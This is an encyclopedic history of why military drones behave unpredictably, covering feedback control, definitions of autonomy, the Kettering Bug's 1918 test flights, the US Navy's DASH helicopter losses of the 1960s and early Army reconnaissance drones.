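# Unpredictable behaviour of autonomous military drones, from the test crashes of the early 1960s to the present

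## How a military drone is controlled, and what makes its behaviour unpredictable

A military drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew aboard. Armed forces use drones for surveillance, strikes, relaying radio traffic and gunnery practice. American engineers launched pilotless "flying bombs" in 1918, but Keane and Carr (2013), in *A Brief History of Early Unmanned Aircraft*, trace the word "drone" to 1936, when Lieutenant Commander Delmar Fahrney of the US Navy applied it to radio-controlled targets. Merlin (2013), in *Crash Course*, a NASA book of accident case studies, objects that the word suggests a mindless robot, when operators, monitors and ground crew are always involved in the flight.

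Military drones have surprised their crews from the beginning. Early ones dived at spectators, flew out of sight over the ocean, or circled at ten times the height the engineers had set. The phrase "gone rogue" covers quite different events, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what each part of a drone does.

### From the operator's hand to the tail

The airframe is the body of the drone, with its engine and the hinged control surfaces that turn it. On an aeroplane, the elevator at the tail tips the nose up or down. The drone's sensors include a barometer, which measures height from air pressure, gyroscopes, which measure rotation, a probe for airspeed and a satellite receiver for position. The autopilot, which may be electronics or software, uses these measurements to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft stays stable and holds its heading, height and speed.

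Some recent drones have a further layer, mission autonomy software, which decides where to go and what to do and passes orders to the autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes this arrangement in a family of jet drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The autopilot handles "the basics of flying the aircraft", while a separate "AI pilot" turns a human's broad directions into specific manoeuvres. Different companies write the two layers, so a fault in one need not involve the other.

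The operator sits at a ground station with controls and screens. A radio link carries commands from the station to the aircraft and measurements (telemetry) back. Many drones also carry a flight termination device, which is used to deliberately end a flight, by destroying the drone or forcing it down, to protect people below.

Suppose an operator wants a drone at 3,000 metres to climb by 50 metres. The operator types in the new height, and the ground station encodes and transmits it. A receiver on the aircraft checks that the message is intact and passes the number to the autopilot. The autopilot compares it with the barometer's reading, works out how far to raise the nose, and drives the small motor that moves the elevator. The nose comes up and the aircraft climbs. Sensors measure the change, a transmitter sends the measurements down, and the figure on the operator's screen rises towards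 3,050. The operator follows the climb only through numbers and perhaps a camera picture, so if the barometer is wrong, the height on the screen is wrong too.

Engineers call it lost link when commands no longer reach the drone. The drone then follows its lost-link procedure, a set of actions that programmers chose in advance, such as climbing, flying to a set point and circling there. The operator may still receive telemetry, and so be able to monitor the drone without being able to steer it.

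### Holding a height

The autopilot compares the wanted height with the measured height many times a second, and each time it corrects whatever difference remains. This is a feedback loop, and nearly everything a drone does in the air depends on such loops.

The loop's gain is how strongly it corrects for a given error. Suppose the rule is to raise the nose one degree above its level-flight position for every ten metres that the aircraft is too low. The autopilot commands five degrees when the aircraft is fifty metres low, one degree when it is ten metres low, and none at the right height, so the climb flattens out as the aircraft arrives. Doubling the gain makes the autopilot command ten degrees at the start, which gets the aircraft to the right height sooner. But an aircraft takes time to respond. If the gain is too high, the aircraft is still climbing when it passes the right height, the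 autopilot pushes the nose down hard, and the aircraft overshoots again on the way down. The swings may die away, or they may grow until the aircraft breaks up or hits the ground. If the gain is too low, the aircraft drifts slowly above and below the right height, and a gust can carry it far from that height before the loop brings it back.

The right gain depends on the aircraft's weight, speed and shape, so engineers choose it for a particular aircraft in particular conditions. The loop also acts only on the sensor's reading, so an autopilot with a blocked barometer can hold the aircraft steadily at the wrong height.

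### Remotely piloted, automatic, autonomous

A person steers a remotely piloted aircraft over a radio link. An automatic aircraft carries out a fixed sequence or holds a set value, without choosing among goals. An autonomous aircraft selects its own actions in flight, within limits people set beforehand. A single flight can combine all three kinds of control, with a person steering the take-off, the autopilot holding a height on the way out, and mission software picking the search pattern.

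Most of the confusion comes from the distinction between automatic and autonomous flight. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* sensibly does not count a drone as autonomous when it loses its link and flies home by a pre-programmed procedure. Onlookers may think the drone is autonomous because nobody is steering it, but people made every choice before take-off.

Usage elsewhere is inconsistent. The UK Ministry of Defence (2010) admitted that definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" differed widely even within the UK. In a document quoted by Drone Wars UK (2011), the ministry warned that companies may describe systems as autonomous that do not meet the military definition. That definition came to require "the ability to understand higher-level intent", a standard that the campaign group Article 36 dismissed as futuristic in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions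 of autonomy, and human control*.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, instead defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), such definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in targeting, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A fairly simple missile could therefore qualify, while a very capable drone that waits for a human's permission to fire would not. The wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning. Readers therefore learn very little about who or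 what was steering a crashed drone from a headline that calls it autonomous.

Most historical drones were remotely piloted or automatic. The flying bombs of 1918 were automatic. The remotely piloted aircraft included DASH, the US Navy's helicopter drone of the early 1960s, and a Navy flying boat that in September 1924 became, according to Keane and Carr, the first aircraft to take off, manoeuvre and land under radio control. Much of the strange behaviour on record therefore comes from machines that did not make decisions.

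### The Kettering Bug

The Bug is a good first case because it had few parts. Charles Kettering, the engineer who invented the electric starter for cars, designed it for the US Army as a cheap one-way weapon. It was a twelve-foot-long biplane that would carry a 200-pound bomb up to 50 miles, with no radio link. *Twenty-Five Years Ahead of Its Time* (Taint, 2018) reconstructs the project from the army's logs. A gyroscope supplied a steady reference for level flight, and a barometer registered changes in height of a few feet. Suction from the engine's crankcase worked the controls through bellows, completing a closed feedback loop without electronics. Kettering took some of the prototype's parts from his own pipe organ and player piano. According to Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, a small air-driven impeller measured distance by turning a cash-register counter, which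 cut the ignition and folded the wings after a set number of turns.

On 14 September 1918 a Bug left its launch track, flew about a hundred feet and crashed nose-first. Kettering's team blamed the carburettor. The engine had given too little thrust to climb, and its vibration had upset the flight controls. Later analysis showed that the pneumatic system had also sucked in splinters of wood.

The flight of 2 October lasted nine seconds. The Bug veered in a circle, scattered the watching officers and crashed. Two days later another one took off and nearly looped. It was meant to level off at 1,000 feet and fly straight, but it circled for twenty minutes at roughly 10,000 feet, a height presumably judged by eye, and then passed out of sight to the east. Kettering said "let the thing stay up there" and left. The Bug came down near Xenia, some 25 miles away, when its fuel ran out. Air University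 puts the whole flight at 45 minutes and more than 60 miles. On 22 October a Bug set for 520 yards flew straight and came down as planned.

The Xenia flight is the most instructive of these. The aircraft was stable enough to stay up until its tank was empty, but it did not hold its height or course. Something in the control loops was wrong, but it is hard to say exactly what. Air University says the wrecks of these flying bombs yielded little evidence about why they had crashed, and it counts only seven successes in the Bug's 24 attempts of 1918 and 1919. Nobody on the ground could correct a Bug once it had left the track, and James Doolittle, the young officer who wrote the final test report, concluded that the ideal aerial torpedo would need radio control.

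### Four sources of surprise

Sometimes a part fails, and the drone's flight may still look steady and deliberate. On 17 October 1918 the US Navy launched a pilotless seaplane with its distance mechanism set for 14,000 yards. The mechanism malfunctioned, but the other controls kept working, so the aircraft flew on and disappeared. Observers last saw it flying straight and level over the ocean.

A drone can also do exactly what people told it to do, in a situation they did not foresee. This happened even before drones had software. Twelve days after the seaplane vanished, the naval officer in charge allowed the next flying bomb only two gallons of fuel, so that it could not go far. The catapult's acceleration threw this small amount to the back of the tank, the engine stalled, and the Navy lost its last Curtiss flying bomb. Software makes such mistakes easier to make, because a program may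 contain thousands of instructions that nobody has tried in combination. For example, a lost-link procedure that sends the drone home in a straight line at 1,500 metres works until someone flies the mission behind a 2,000-metre ridge. Testing each component would not reveal the problem, because none of them has failed.

Trained software is harder to check than written software because no programmer wrote the rule it follows. Engineers show a neural network many examples and let a procedure adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers. They hope the network will generalise, meaning that it will also give good answers for inputs that were not among the examples, but it may not. A network that learned to find runways from pictures of dry concrete might mistake a wet road for a runway. The engineers could search its millions of numbers without finding a line to correct,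 whereas in written software they can read the instruction that caused the error.

Finally, an enemy may interfere with a drone's signals. Jamming drowns out a radio or satellite signal and spoofing replaces it with a false one, so a working drone acts on missing or false information. Past reliability is a poor guide to behaviour under such interference, because the enemy looks for situations the tests left out. The US Department of Defense's revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), therefore calls for weapons that work as expected "against adaptive adversaries".

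These causes are often hard to tell apart during a flight. A jammed link and a broken receiver, for example, can look identical from the ground station. The 2012 version of the directive, in the Federation of American Scientists' extract, listed malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks together with human error and failures of "human-machine interaction".

That last item matters because a drone can confuse its operator while working correctly. In October 1973 Einar Enevoldson, a NASA research pilot, flew a three-eighths-scale F-15 from a ground cockpit, with flight instruments and a television picture from the aircraft's nose. Merlin reports that his heart beat 130 to 140 times a minute during the flawless nine-minute flight, against the 70 to 80 typical of a test flight from a real cockpit. Without the physical sensations of flight, time seemed to him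 to speed up. When he repeated the mission in a simulator, he had to run it at one and a half times real speed before the pace felt the same. If an operator's screen freezes and the drone then turns away and begins to climb, it may be following its lost-link procedure exactly as programmed, and the operator may have no way of knowing. The 2023 directive sensibly requires weapon interfaces to give "transparent feedback on system status", but this does not help much when the link that carries the feedback is down.

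### What kinds of record exist

Accident boards usually produce the best evidence. In July 1974 a parachute failed to separate as a helicopter caught the same scale-model F-15 in mid-air. According to Merlin, the board found that the crew chief had assembled the release mechanism wrongly and that an inspector had missed the error. It also found that the manufacturer's design allowed the wrong assembly and that the instructions were spread across several documents. Few other sources explain as much beyond the immediate cause. But a board needs wreckage or telemetry, and the organisation that lost the aircraft often appoints its members.

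Government auditors are more independent. Their reports cover costs, schedules and the number of aircraft lost well, but are weaker at explaining why a particular aircraft crashed. Companies have the data and release statements early, but they also have a product to sell. General Atomics, for example, gave the cause of its YFQ-42A's crash in April 2026 in one phrase of an announcement that flights had resumed. Such a statement may well be true, but it seldom contains enough detail for an outsider to check.

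Press reports establish dates and places, but they depend on what officials will tell reporters. When the Bug came down near Xenia, farmers searched for the missing pilot and the local newspaper prepared a story. Army officers pointed to Colonel Henry "Hap" Arnold, who happened to be wearing a flying jacket, and said he was the pilot and had baled out. They then had the story suppressed.

Arnold's recollection of the flight of 2 October shows the weakness of memoirs. In a passage reproduced in Dayton Unknown's *The Kettering Bug* (2023), he wrote that the Bug, "seeming to spot the group of brass hats below, dived on them" several times, but the log records a flight of only nine seconds. He may have merged it with the wilder flight two days later. Hill Air Force Base's *Science at War* gives a plainer account, in which the Bug climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed. The same page, however,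 dates the Xenia flight to 5 October, a day later than the log does.

Later histories can also contain errors. Keane and Carr credit the Bug with eight successes in 36 flights, but Air University's count gives that figure for the Bug and the Navy's flying bomb combined. Some records are missing, and Taint found no written reports of the four Bug flights on Long Island after the war. Many others were kept secret. In *Air Force UAVs*, Ehrhard (2010) had to reconstruct the history of America's secret reconnaissance drones from declassified documents, open sources and interviews, because even the name of the office that funded them was classified until 1992. Any count of American drone losses from those decades is probably too low.

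## The drone crashes of the early 1960s

The Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter (DASH) left a fuller record than the secret reconnaissance drones of its day. According to Pappas (2010), in *Navy's First Fleet-Fielded UAV System*, more than a hundred American destroyers carried it, and a captain had to hold a formal investigation whenever one crashed. Gyrodyne, a small company on Long Island, built it as the QH-50. The Navy reportedly lost 27 of the first service version, the QH-50C, between November 1962 and January 1963, almost as soon as ships began to receive it.

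The Navy wanted DASH because its sonar had begun to outrange its weapons. By the mid-1950s a destroyer could detect a submarine nearly 10,000 yards (about nine kilometres) away. According to Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026), an article on a naval history blog, even a 40-knot torpedo needed seven and a half minutes to cover that distance, by which time the submarine could have moved. It made more sense to fly the torpedo to the target and drop it alongside. The ASROC rocket could do this, but it reached five miles at most and nobody could steer it after launch. DASH could carry two homing torpedoes some 22 miles, and the crew could call it back if the submarine turned out to be friendly. Its two rotors turned in opposite directions on one mast, so it needed no tail rotor and fitted on the small decks of Second World War destroyers.

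The Navy did not expect a DASH drone to last long. A DASH cost about $100,000 and an ASROC booster about $5,000, so in wartime the drone would pay for itself after 20 attacks. *Summary of ARPA-ASO, TTO Aerial Platform Programs* (Tietzel, VanderLind and Brown, 1975), a review for the Pentagon's research agency, reports that the Navy's original concept even allowed for the drone's own weapon destroying it. An average of eight flying hours between losses therefore seemed acceptable.

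### From the flight deck to the combat information centre

*The DASH Weapon System*, a history by the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation, an organisation devoted to the maker's past, describes a typical attack. A controller stood at a console beside the hangar, with a stick for direction, a wheel for height and a knob for heading. Two cables ran from the ship to the drone, one to start the engine and one to power the gyroscopes. The controller set a height, applied full power and released the cable that held the drone to the deck. The drone climbed to that height, levelled off and flew away on the chosen heading.

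Meanwhile a second controller watched the drone on radar in the combat information centre (CIC), the room inside the ship where radar and sonar information is combined. This controller set the CIC dials to the drone's current speed, heading and height, and took over on a signal. A mismatch would have made the drone turn or change height at once, because it acted on whatever values it received. The CIC controller then steered the drone until its radar position matched the submarine's sonar position, armed a torpedo and released it. On the way back the deck controller took over again and landed the drone by reducing its height until the skids touched the deck.

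A command passed through a series of devices between the controller's stick and the drone's rotors. When the controller pushed the stick to the right, the console produced a digital signal, and a coder turned it into audio tones. A UHF radio transmitter sent the tones to the drone, which had to be in its line of sight. The drone's receiver recovered the tones from the radio signal, and a decoder converted them into a voltage. An amplifier combined this voltage with readings from the gyroscopes and the height sensor to calculate how far the rotor controls had to move. It then drove clutches in an electromechanical actuator, which had separate channels for pitch, roll, yaw and collective. Collective is the angle of all the rotor blades together, and raising it increases lift.

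The operator used the stick to set targets for the drone's feedback loops, so even a remotely piloted aircraft like DASH depended on its autopilot to stay upright and at the right height.

### An order for an aircraft that had not flown

The Navy approved development of the QH-50C on 4 February 1960 and asked for two aircraft for research. It ordered another 15 for testing on 1 April and authorised production on 4 April. The QH-50C first flew on 6 April 1961, with a safety pilot aboard, and first flew without one on 25 January 1962. These dates come from the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *The Model QH-50C DASH*. No version of DASH had flown unmanned when the Navy authorised production. The smaller QH-50A first flew unmanned in August 1960.

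Experience with the QH-50A was of limited help because the new model was largely a new aircraft. It had a 255-horsepower turbine instead of 72-horsepower piston engines, so it needed a new transmission. The blades of the ground-test aircraft cracked in February and March 1961, and in May a bearing in its transmission disintegrated after only 26 hours of running. Such problems are common in prototypes, but this model had been ordered into production more than a year earlier.

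The Navy rushed DASH because the shipyards refitting old destroyers with hangars for it were three years ahead of schedule, and finished ships were going to sea with empty hangars. In December 1960 the deadline for the first two aircraft passed without a delivery, and the Navy responded by ordering 42 more. Pappas writes that a planned seven-year development shrank to three years. Testing revealed many faults, and Gyrodyne proposed modifications, but the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation says the Navy turned them down because they would have stopped the production line. The Navy called this policy "Concurrent Development and Production", an early case of what defence officials now call concurrency.

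On 15 November 1962 a controller flew a QH-50C from San Clemente Island, off California, to the destroyer USS *Buck*, the first ship to receive one. The foundation's other history dates the *Buck*'s first deployment to 7 January 1963. By the end of that January, according to the foundation, 27 drones had gone.

Twenty-seven crashes is a surprisingly large number for so few ships. Paul Morgan, who joined the destroyer USS *Ault* as its DASH officer in September 1963, recalled in a letter to the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation that his was the seventh operational detachment. Each destroyer carried two drones, so seven detachments would have had 14. Morgan may have been counting only the Atlantic Fleet, but there still cannot have been many drones at sea eight months earlier. Most of the 27 probably crashed at training and test sites, unless the count covers a longer period than the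 foundation says. The reference article *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* (2004) places all 27 crashes in the first two months of operational deployment, but it lists the foundation's website among its main sources, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

### Why the drone could not hold its height

The foundation traces the main problem to the height-control loop. The design relied on a radar altimeter, which sends a radio signal downwards and times the echo. The Navy was to supply the altimeter, but its contractor failed to deliver one that met the programme's needs, and no other suitable model was available for a remotely controlled helicopter.

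If a controller sets a height of 60 metres and the altimeter reads 40 metres too high, the amplifier receives a reading of 100 when the drone is really at 60. It then lowers the collective, and the drone sinks until the altimeter reads 60, at a true height of 20 metres. If the altimeter reads 70 metres too high, the same loop flies the drone into the sea. An erratic reading is also dangerous, because the loop keeps correcting for errors that do not exist, and close to the water one false correction downwards may be enough to crash the drone. A pilot aboard would see the water and pull up, but the controller in the CIC could not see outside and had no reading of the drone's height.

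Gyrodyne's solution was to measure height from air pressure instead. This is harder on a helicopter than on an aeroplane, because the rotors change the pressure of the air around them. The loaded QH-50C weighed 7.33 pounds per square foot of the circle its rotors swept, so in a hover the air pressure just below the rotors was, on average, higher than the pressure just above them by the same 7.33 pounds per square foot. Near sea level, air pressure falls by that amount over a climb of about 29 metres. A barometer in the wrong place could therefore misjudge the height by a large fraction of 29 metres, on an aircraft that often flew below 100 metres.

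The error would also grow as the loop responded to it. When the loop raises the collective, the pressure under the rotors goes up. A barometer there registers this as a loss of height, so the loop raises the collective further. Gyrodyne put the pressure intake at the top of the upper rotor shaft, above the downwash, and patented the arrangement. The foundation says this had fixed the problem by 6 June 1963, and the Navy then ordered 127 more aircraft.

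In the foundation's general history of DASH, vibration under full load instead upset a *barometric* height sensor, several aircraft crashed, and the Navy grounded the first batch of 80 on 5 June 1963, with a fix ready by 1 July. The height loop fails in both accounts, but the sensor and the date differ. They could describe two successive faults, since vibration could have upset the barometric sensor only after Gyrodyne had fitted it.

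January is the more believable date for the main grounding. The foundation and a former officer of USS *Perkins* both describe a DASH flying in front of President Kennedy in June 1963, and a grounding from 5 June to 1 July would have left only the first four days of that month for the flight. C. F. Bigsby, who finished his training as a controller that spring, also remembered that the Navy had grounded the drones during his short time on a destroyer, which ended in June. This fits a grounding that began in January and lasted for months. But Bigsby recalled that engineers were investigating the electromechanical actuator, the last device in the chain from stick to rotor, and he blamed neither altimeter. The engineers may have found more than one fault during the grounding.

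### Drones that responded and still disappeared

The barometric sensor gave the autopilot a usable height reading, but the controller still could not see that reading. Tietzel and colleagues note that the drones the Navy first deployed on ships had no telemetry, although the ones it used for crew training sent 14 measurements to the instructor. Morgan remembered hesitating before disconnecting the cables on deck, because after that his only information would be what he could see.

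Once a DASH drone was out of sight of the deck, the ship could track it only by radar, and the drone was so small that its echo was weak. A transponder, which answers a radar pulse with a strong signal of its own, would have cost $2,500 per drone, about a fortieth of the drone's price. According to Pappas, the Navy's aviation bureau declined to buy it, and many drones vanished as they passed over the radar horizon. Even a good echo gave only the drone's position. The NHA Historical Society, which covers naval helicopter history, notes that the controller in the ship's combat information center could see neither the aircraft nor its altitude, and occasionally lost control.

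A drone in working order could be lost if its radar echo faded while it was making a turn the controller had ordered. The controller could not tell whether the drone had finished the turn, failed to turn or crashed, and had to guess its position when giving the next command. The drone carried out that command from its actual position, which could take it farther away. After a few such guesses, nobody knew where to look, and the drone ran out of fuel.

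The Navy found evidence of this in a different mission. From 1965 some destroyers flew SNOOPY, a DASH with a television camera, to watch where their shells were landing in Vietnam. The foundation says the pictures showed drones responding to commands while the controllers did not know where the drones were. Loss rates also support this. Tietzel and colleagues give an average of 250 flying hours per loss in Atlantic Fleet training and 176 in Pacific Fleet training between 1962 and 1969. In fleet operations in February 1968 the average was about 60. Telemetry was surely not the only reason for the difference, since training units also had instructors on hand and probably flew easier missions.

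Sometimes the controller's own mistake produced behaviour that looked like a malfunction. Peter Berg, the DASH officer on USS *John A. Bole* in 1965 and 1966, once forgot to align his drone's gyroscope with the ship's, and the drone swung round by 180 degrees after lifting off. This reversed left and right and forward and back on the stick, but the height control still worked normally. Berg had less than an hour of fuel and spent about 55 minutes learning to fly with the controls reversed. At one point he tried to send the drone away and it flew straight over the ship's funnel, but he landed it safely. Joel Labow of USS *McCloy* had the same problem in 1969, in front of a group of Brazilian admirals, after borrowing a control box from a ship with the opposite wiring.

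Bill Brown, operations officer of USS *Fiske*, filled in the accident reports for three other drones lost in four months. Two had hovered until their fuel ran out, and the third had flown over the horizon in a straight line. Tietzel and colleagues describe two automatic features that would explain these outcomes. If the radio signal vanished, the drone hovered at its last commanded height and heading. A memory function also let it fly on indefinitely with the last command it had received, so a drone that still picked up the ship's radio wave but could not decode new instructions would presumably have continued on its old course.

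The lack of instruments also hid power settling, a danger peculiar to helicopters. A helicopter that descends vertically can sink into its own downwash, and raising the collective then no longer stops the descent. Jim Diehl, a controller on USS *Warrington*, began a descent from a hover at about 1,000 feet. At 700 feet he commanded more lift, and soon the maximum, but the drone kept falling until it was about 200 feet above the sea. Tietzel and colleagues attribute the loss of three later QH-50s carrying expensive equipment to power settling. They recommended a sensor to detect its onset, because a remote pilot does not feel the cues that a pilot on board would.

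### A chain without backups

DASH was also vulnerable to ordinary breakdowns. The foundation says that none of its control systems had a backup, on the ship or in the air, so the failure of one component could lose the aircraft. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Imagine a drone with 20 parts, each of which works on 99.5% of flights, and suppose that it crashes if any of them fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 parts work is

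0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. Each part fails only once in 200 flights, but the drone crashes on almost one flight in ten. To bring that down to one flight in a hundred, every part would have to work 99.95% of the time, which means a tenth as many failures. Adding parts makes things worse: 40 parts of the original quality would give about 82%.

With flights of about an hour, the 20-part drone would last roughly ten hours on average, enough to meet the Navy's original standard of eight hours. A designer working to that standard had little reason to pay for better parts. DASH flew with commercial-grade transistors until a test aircraft crashed at Gyrodyne's plant in the late 1960s. Investigators found "purple plague" in the transistors of its control amplifier, through which every steering command passed. Purple plague is a brittle compound that forms where gold wires meet aluminium contacts,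 and it can break the connection. Tietzel and colleagues report that engineers then replaced the transistors with a military-standard type in the QH-50s that the research agency was using.

The gyroscopes were also unreliable. Virg Erwin was demonstrating a DASH from USS *Fred T. Berry* for a visiting admiral when the drone stopped responding to the control stick. It banked steeply, raced across the flight deck, missed the ship by 20 feet and tried to reverse direction. The two sets of rotor blades struck each other and shattered. Erwin blamed this crash, and a nearly identical one three months later, on a stabilising gyro that tended to fail without warning.

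Pappas disagrees with the foundation about the ship's half of the system, and says it had two transmitters, two antennas and duplicate coding equipment. Backups on the ship could not have saved a drone with a failed amplifier, and it is unclear whether crews could always use them. On USS *James E. Kyes*, the transmitter went dead and left a drone hovering at a distance with five minutes of fuel. Roger Donnay, an electronics technician, hit the transmitter with his fist and it came back on. It failed again as the drone was coming over the side of the ship, and he hit it again. Apparently nobody switched to a second transmitter, if the ship had one. Donnay later found dirty contacts and a missed maintenance check.

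### Counting the losses

By 1 June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of the 746 QH-50C and QH-50D drones built for DASH, or 55%. The foundation also reports that 142 of the 378 QH-50Cs survived in 1970. If the two counts cover the same losses, the Navy had lost about 62% of the QH-50Cs and about 48% of the improved QH-50Ds, which had spent less time in service.

Pappas says the Navy's plan allowed one loss for every 24 flying hours and that the fleets did four times better, with 100 hours per loss in the Atlantic and 117 in the Pacific. The planned figure is close to the break-even point in the comparison with ASROC, where a drone paid for itself after 20 attacks of about an hour each. But that comparison assumed wartime use. In peacetime, crews had to practise constantly, and they lost drones without sinking any submarines. At the February 1968 rate of one loss per 60 hours, the fleet was losing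 eight drones a month, and a destroyer that flew four hours a month could expect to lose one about every 15 months.

The usual breakdown of causes is uncertain. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation gives figures that it attributes to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress: 80% of the losses came from electronic failures on the ship or the drone, 10% from controller error, 5% from enemy action over Vietnam and 5% from airframe or engine failures. Naval Gazing gives the same figures for electronic failures and controller error but lists the remaining 10% as other causes. The blog Navy Matters assigns that 10% to engine and airframe failures. The disagreement is about roughly 20 drones that may have been shot down, and the foundation says that nobody knows the Vietnam losses accurately.

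The 80% figure is more doubtful. Tietzel and colleagues, who had access to the research agency's files, found that most losses were unexplained because too little data had survived, and that many reports listed the cause as undetermined. It is also unclear how to classify the loss of a drone that was working properly but had disappeared from radar. An investigator could call it an electronic failure, because the ship lacked adequate tracking, or an error by the controller. The electronics probably caused more losses than anything else, as the review, the veterans and the foundation all suggest, but the 80% is best treated as an estimate.

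### Who was to blame

The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation maintains that the airframe was sound and blames the radio-controlled flight control system that the Navy supplied and, in its view, insisted on using. This position is to be expected from an organisation devoted to the maker's memory. The foundation's *DASH Weapon System* also dismisses the congressman who publicised the GAO's investigation as a political opportunist.

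The foundation's case is strongest for the winter of 1962–63, when the autopilot depended on an altimeter that never worked as promised, but it is weaker as a general explanation. Cecil Houk, who taught electronics maintenance for DASH, recalled that early QH-50Ds crashed because the transmission lacked an oil passage and the rotor mast snapped. In September 1965 an officer of USS *Van Voorhis* reported a puff of white smoke and a crash after an engine failure. The foundation also concedes that the Navy planned its destroyer refits around Gyrodyne's promises about a model that did not yet exist.

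GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970) criticises the Navy's decision to start production too early, which supports the foundation on this point. But early production would have been costly whoever had supplied the faulty part, because by the time testing revealed a fault, it was already in dozens of aircraft. GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing The AN/SQS-26 Surface Ship Sonar System* makes the same complaint about the long-range sonar that was supposed to find targets for DASH. Many of the DASH destroyers never received that sonar, so they carried a drone that could fly much further than they could detect a submarine.

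Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson described other problems in an internal letter to the Chief of Naval Operations on 28 September 1970. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH* reproduces the letter. Anderson complained that controllers were trained quickly, served for about two years and then left the programme for good. They learned emergency procedures from lectures because the Navy had no simulator. Surface officers operated the drones while aviators administered them, and Anderson wrote that "no single person or command has been responsible." DASH had the lowest priority for aviation money, so spare parts were short.

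The foundation presents the letter as evidence that naval aviators withheld support from the programme because they feared losing their jobs to drones, but Anderson does not make that accusation. He also does not mention the altimeter. He was an enthusiast for the aircraft and listed 17 further uses for it. Because he was writing more than seven years after the first grounding, his letter is better evidence about the late 1960s than about 1963.

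There is some support for him on that later period. Chris Zirps, who oversaw anti-submarine warfare for the Atlantic destroyer force from about 1967 to 1969, recalled that many ships hardly flew their drones and that maintenance suffered. Zirps also recalled that losses fell to about one in 360 hours after the command required four hours of flying a month. This is the recollection of someone with a stake in the result, and the figure is far better than the others. Japan's experience also gives him some support. Its navy bought 17 drones and reported only three losses by 1977, according to Naval Gazing, although the navy may have changed the electronics. In Smithsonian magazine's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War*, Roger Connor, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, blames both electronic malfunctions and operator error. That seems fair for the programme as a whole, but in the first winter the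 drones lacked a working altimeter and could not reliably hold their height, a fault that better training would not have fixed.

### The Army's drones and the Ryan 147A

The US Army was also testing drones in this period, and these depended much less on a remote pilot. The SD-3, from Republic Aviation, was a small propeller-driven aircraft for short-range reconnaissance. It flew some flights automatically on a preset course and others by radio command from the ground. According to notes by Periscope Film, an archive that holds footage of the trials, the first ones crashed because of a design flaw in the oil system. Later flights succeeded. Republic built 50 for evaluation, but the SD-3 never entered service.

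Fairchild's SD-5 was far more ambitious, an 11-metre jet meant to fly deep into enemy territory, photograph targets and return. It first flew in May 1960 (Parsch, 2004, *Fairchild SD-5 Osprey*). By February 1962 it had made 13 successful flights, two partly successful ones and four failures, a failure rate of about one in five. These counts come from an article in the trade magazine *Missiles and Rockets*, filed with an Army fact sheet in the CIA's archive, *SD-5 Drone Characteristics and Capabilities* (1962). The article does not define a partial success or explain the failures, though it reports that guidance trouble had recently stopped one launch. Fairchild's engineers said that none of the failures had come from the parachutes and airbags used to land the aircraft.

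These results are not directly comparable with DASH's, since test flights of a prototype are riskier than routine flights. But the SD-5's failures happened during trials, when no operational unit depended on it. The Army had spent more than $75 million on the project when it cancelled it for budget reasons in November 1962, the month the *Buck* received its first DASH.

The Ryan 147A was an early conversion of the Firebee target drone into a reconnaissance aircraft for the Air Force. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* traces how the Firebee, a gunnery target in the 1950s, became an intelligence-gathering drone in the 1960s. The 147A was automatic because it followed a course that people had programmed before launch. It was also part of the secret reconnaissance work whose history Ehrhard later had to reconstruct, and its trials drew none of the public scrutiny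 that DASH received.

None of these aircraft was autonomous in today's sense, though the SD-5 came closest. A magnetic drum stored its complete flight plan, and an inertial navigation system steered it along the route and switched on its cameras over the targets. A radar in the nose scanned the ground ahead and could override the plan to make the aircraft climb over a hill. But engineers had set the rule for clearing obstacles, and the aircraft then returned to the planned route. It could not choose another target, and a ground station took control by radio for the last part of the flight and brought it down.

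## When the autopilot has the wrong model of the aircraft

The first QH-50Cs apparently crashed because their autopilots received false height readings. An autopilot can also crash an aircraft when every sensor is accurate, if it makes the wrong correction. The right correction depends on how the aircraft will react, so engineers design an autopilot around a model, a set of numbers and equations that describe the aircraft's weight, balance and behaviour in the air. A mistake in the model can affect every correction the autopilot makes.

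### The control law

The most common rule for computing a correction adds three terms together. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook on control engineering, give it in this form:

u = kp × e + ki × ∫e dt + kd × de/dt

Here u is the correction, for example the angle by which the autopilot raises the nose above its level-flight position. The error e is the target value minus the measured value, and t is time. The integral ∫e dt is the error added up over time, and de/dt is the rate at which the error is changing. The gains kp, ki and kd set the weight of each term.

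In the earlier example, the aircraft was 50 metres too low and the autopilot commanded five degrees of nose-up, so kp was 0.1 degrees per metre. Suppose that kd is 0.4 degrees for each metre per second, and that ki is zero. Once the aircraft is climbing at five metres per second, the error is shrinking at that rate, so the last term subtracts two degrees. With 30 metres to go, the command is 3 − 2 = 1 degree. With 20 metres to go it is zero, and after that the autopilot pushes the nose down, although the aircraft is still too low. This effect, called damping, slows the climb before the aircraft reaches the right height and prevents most of the overshoot.

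The last term, which provides the damping, also reacts to measurement errors. If an error makes the height reading jump by two metres in a tenth of a second, the autopilot calculates a climb rate of 20 metres per second and pushes the nose down by eight degrees. Åström and Murray warn that noisy sensors can produce large unwanted control signals in this way.

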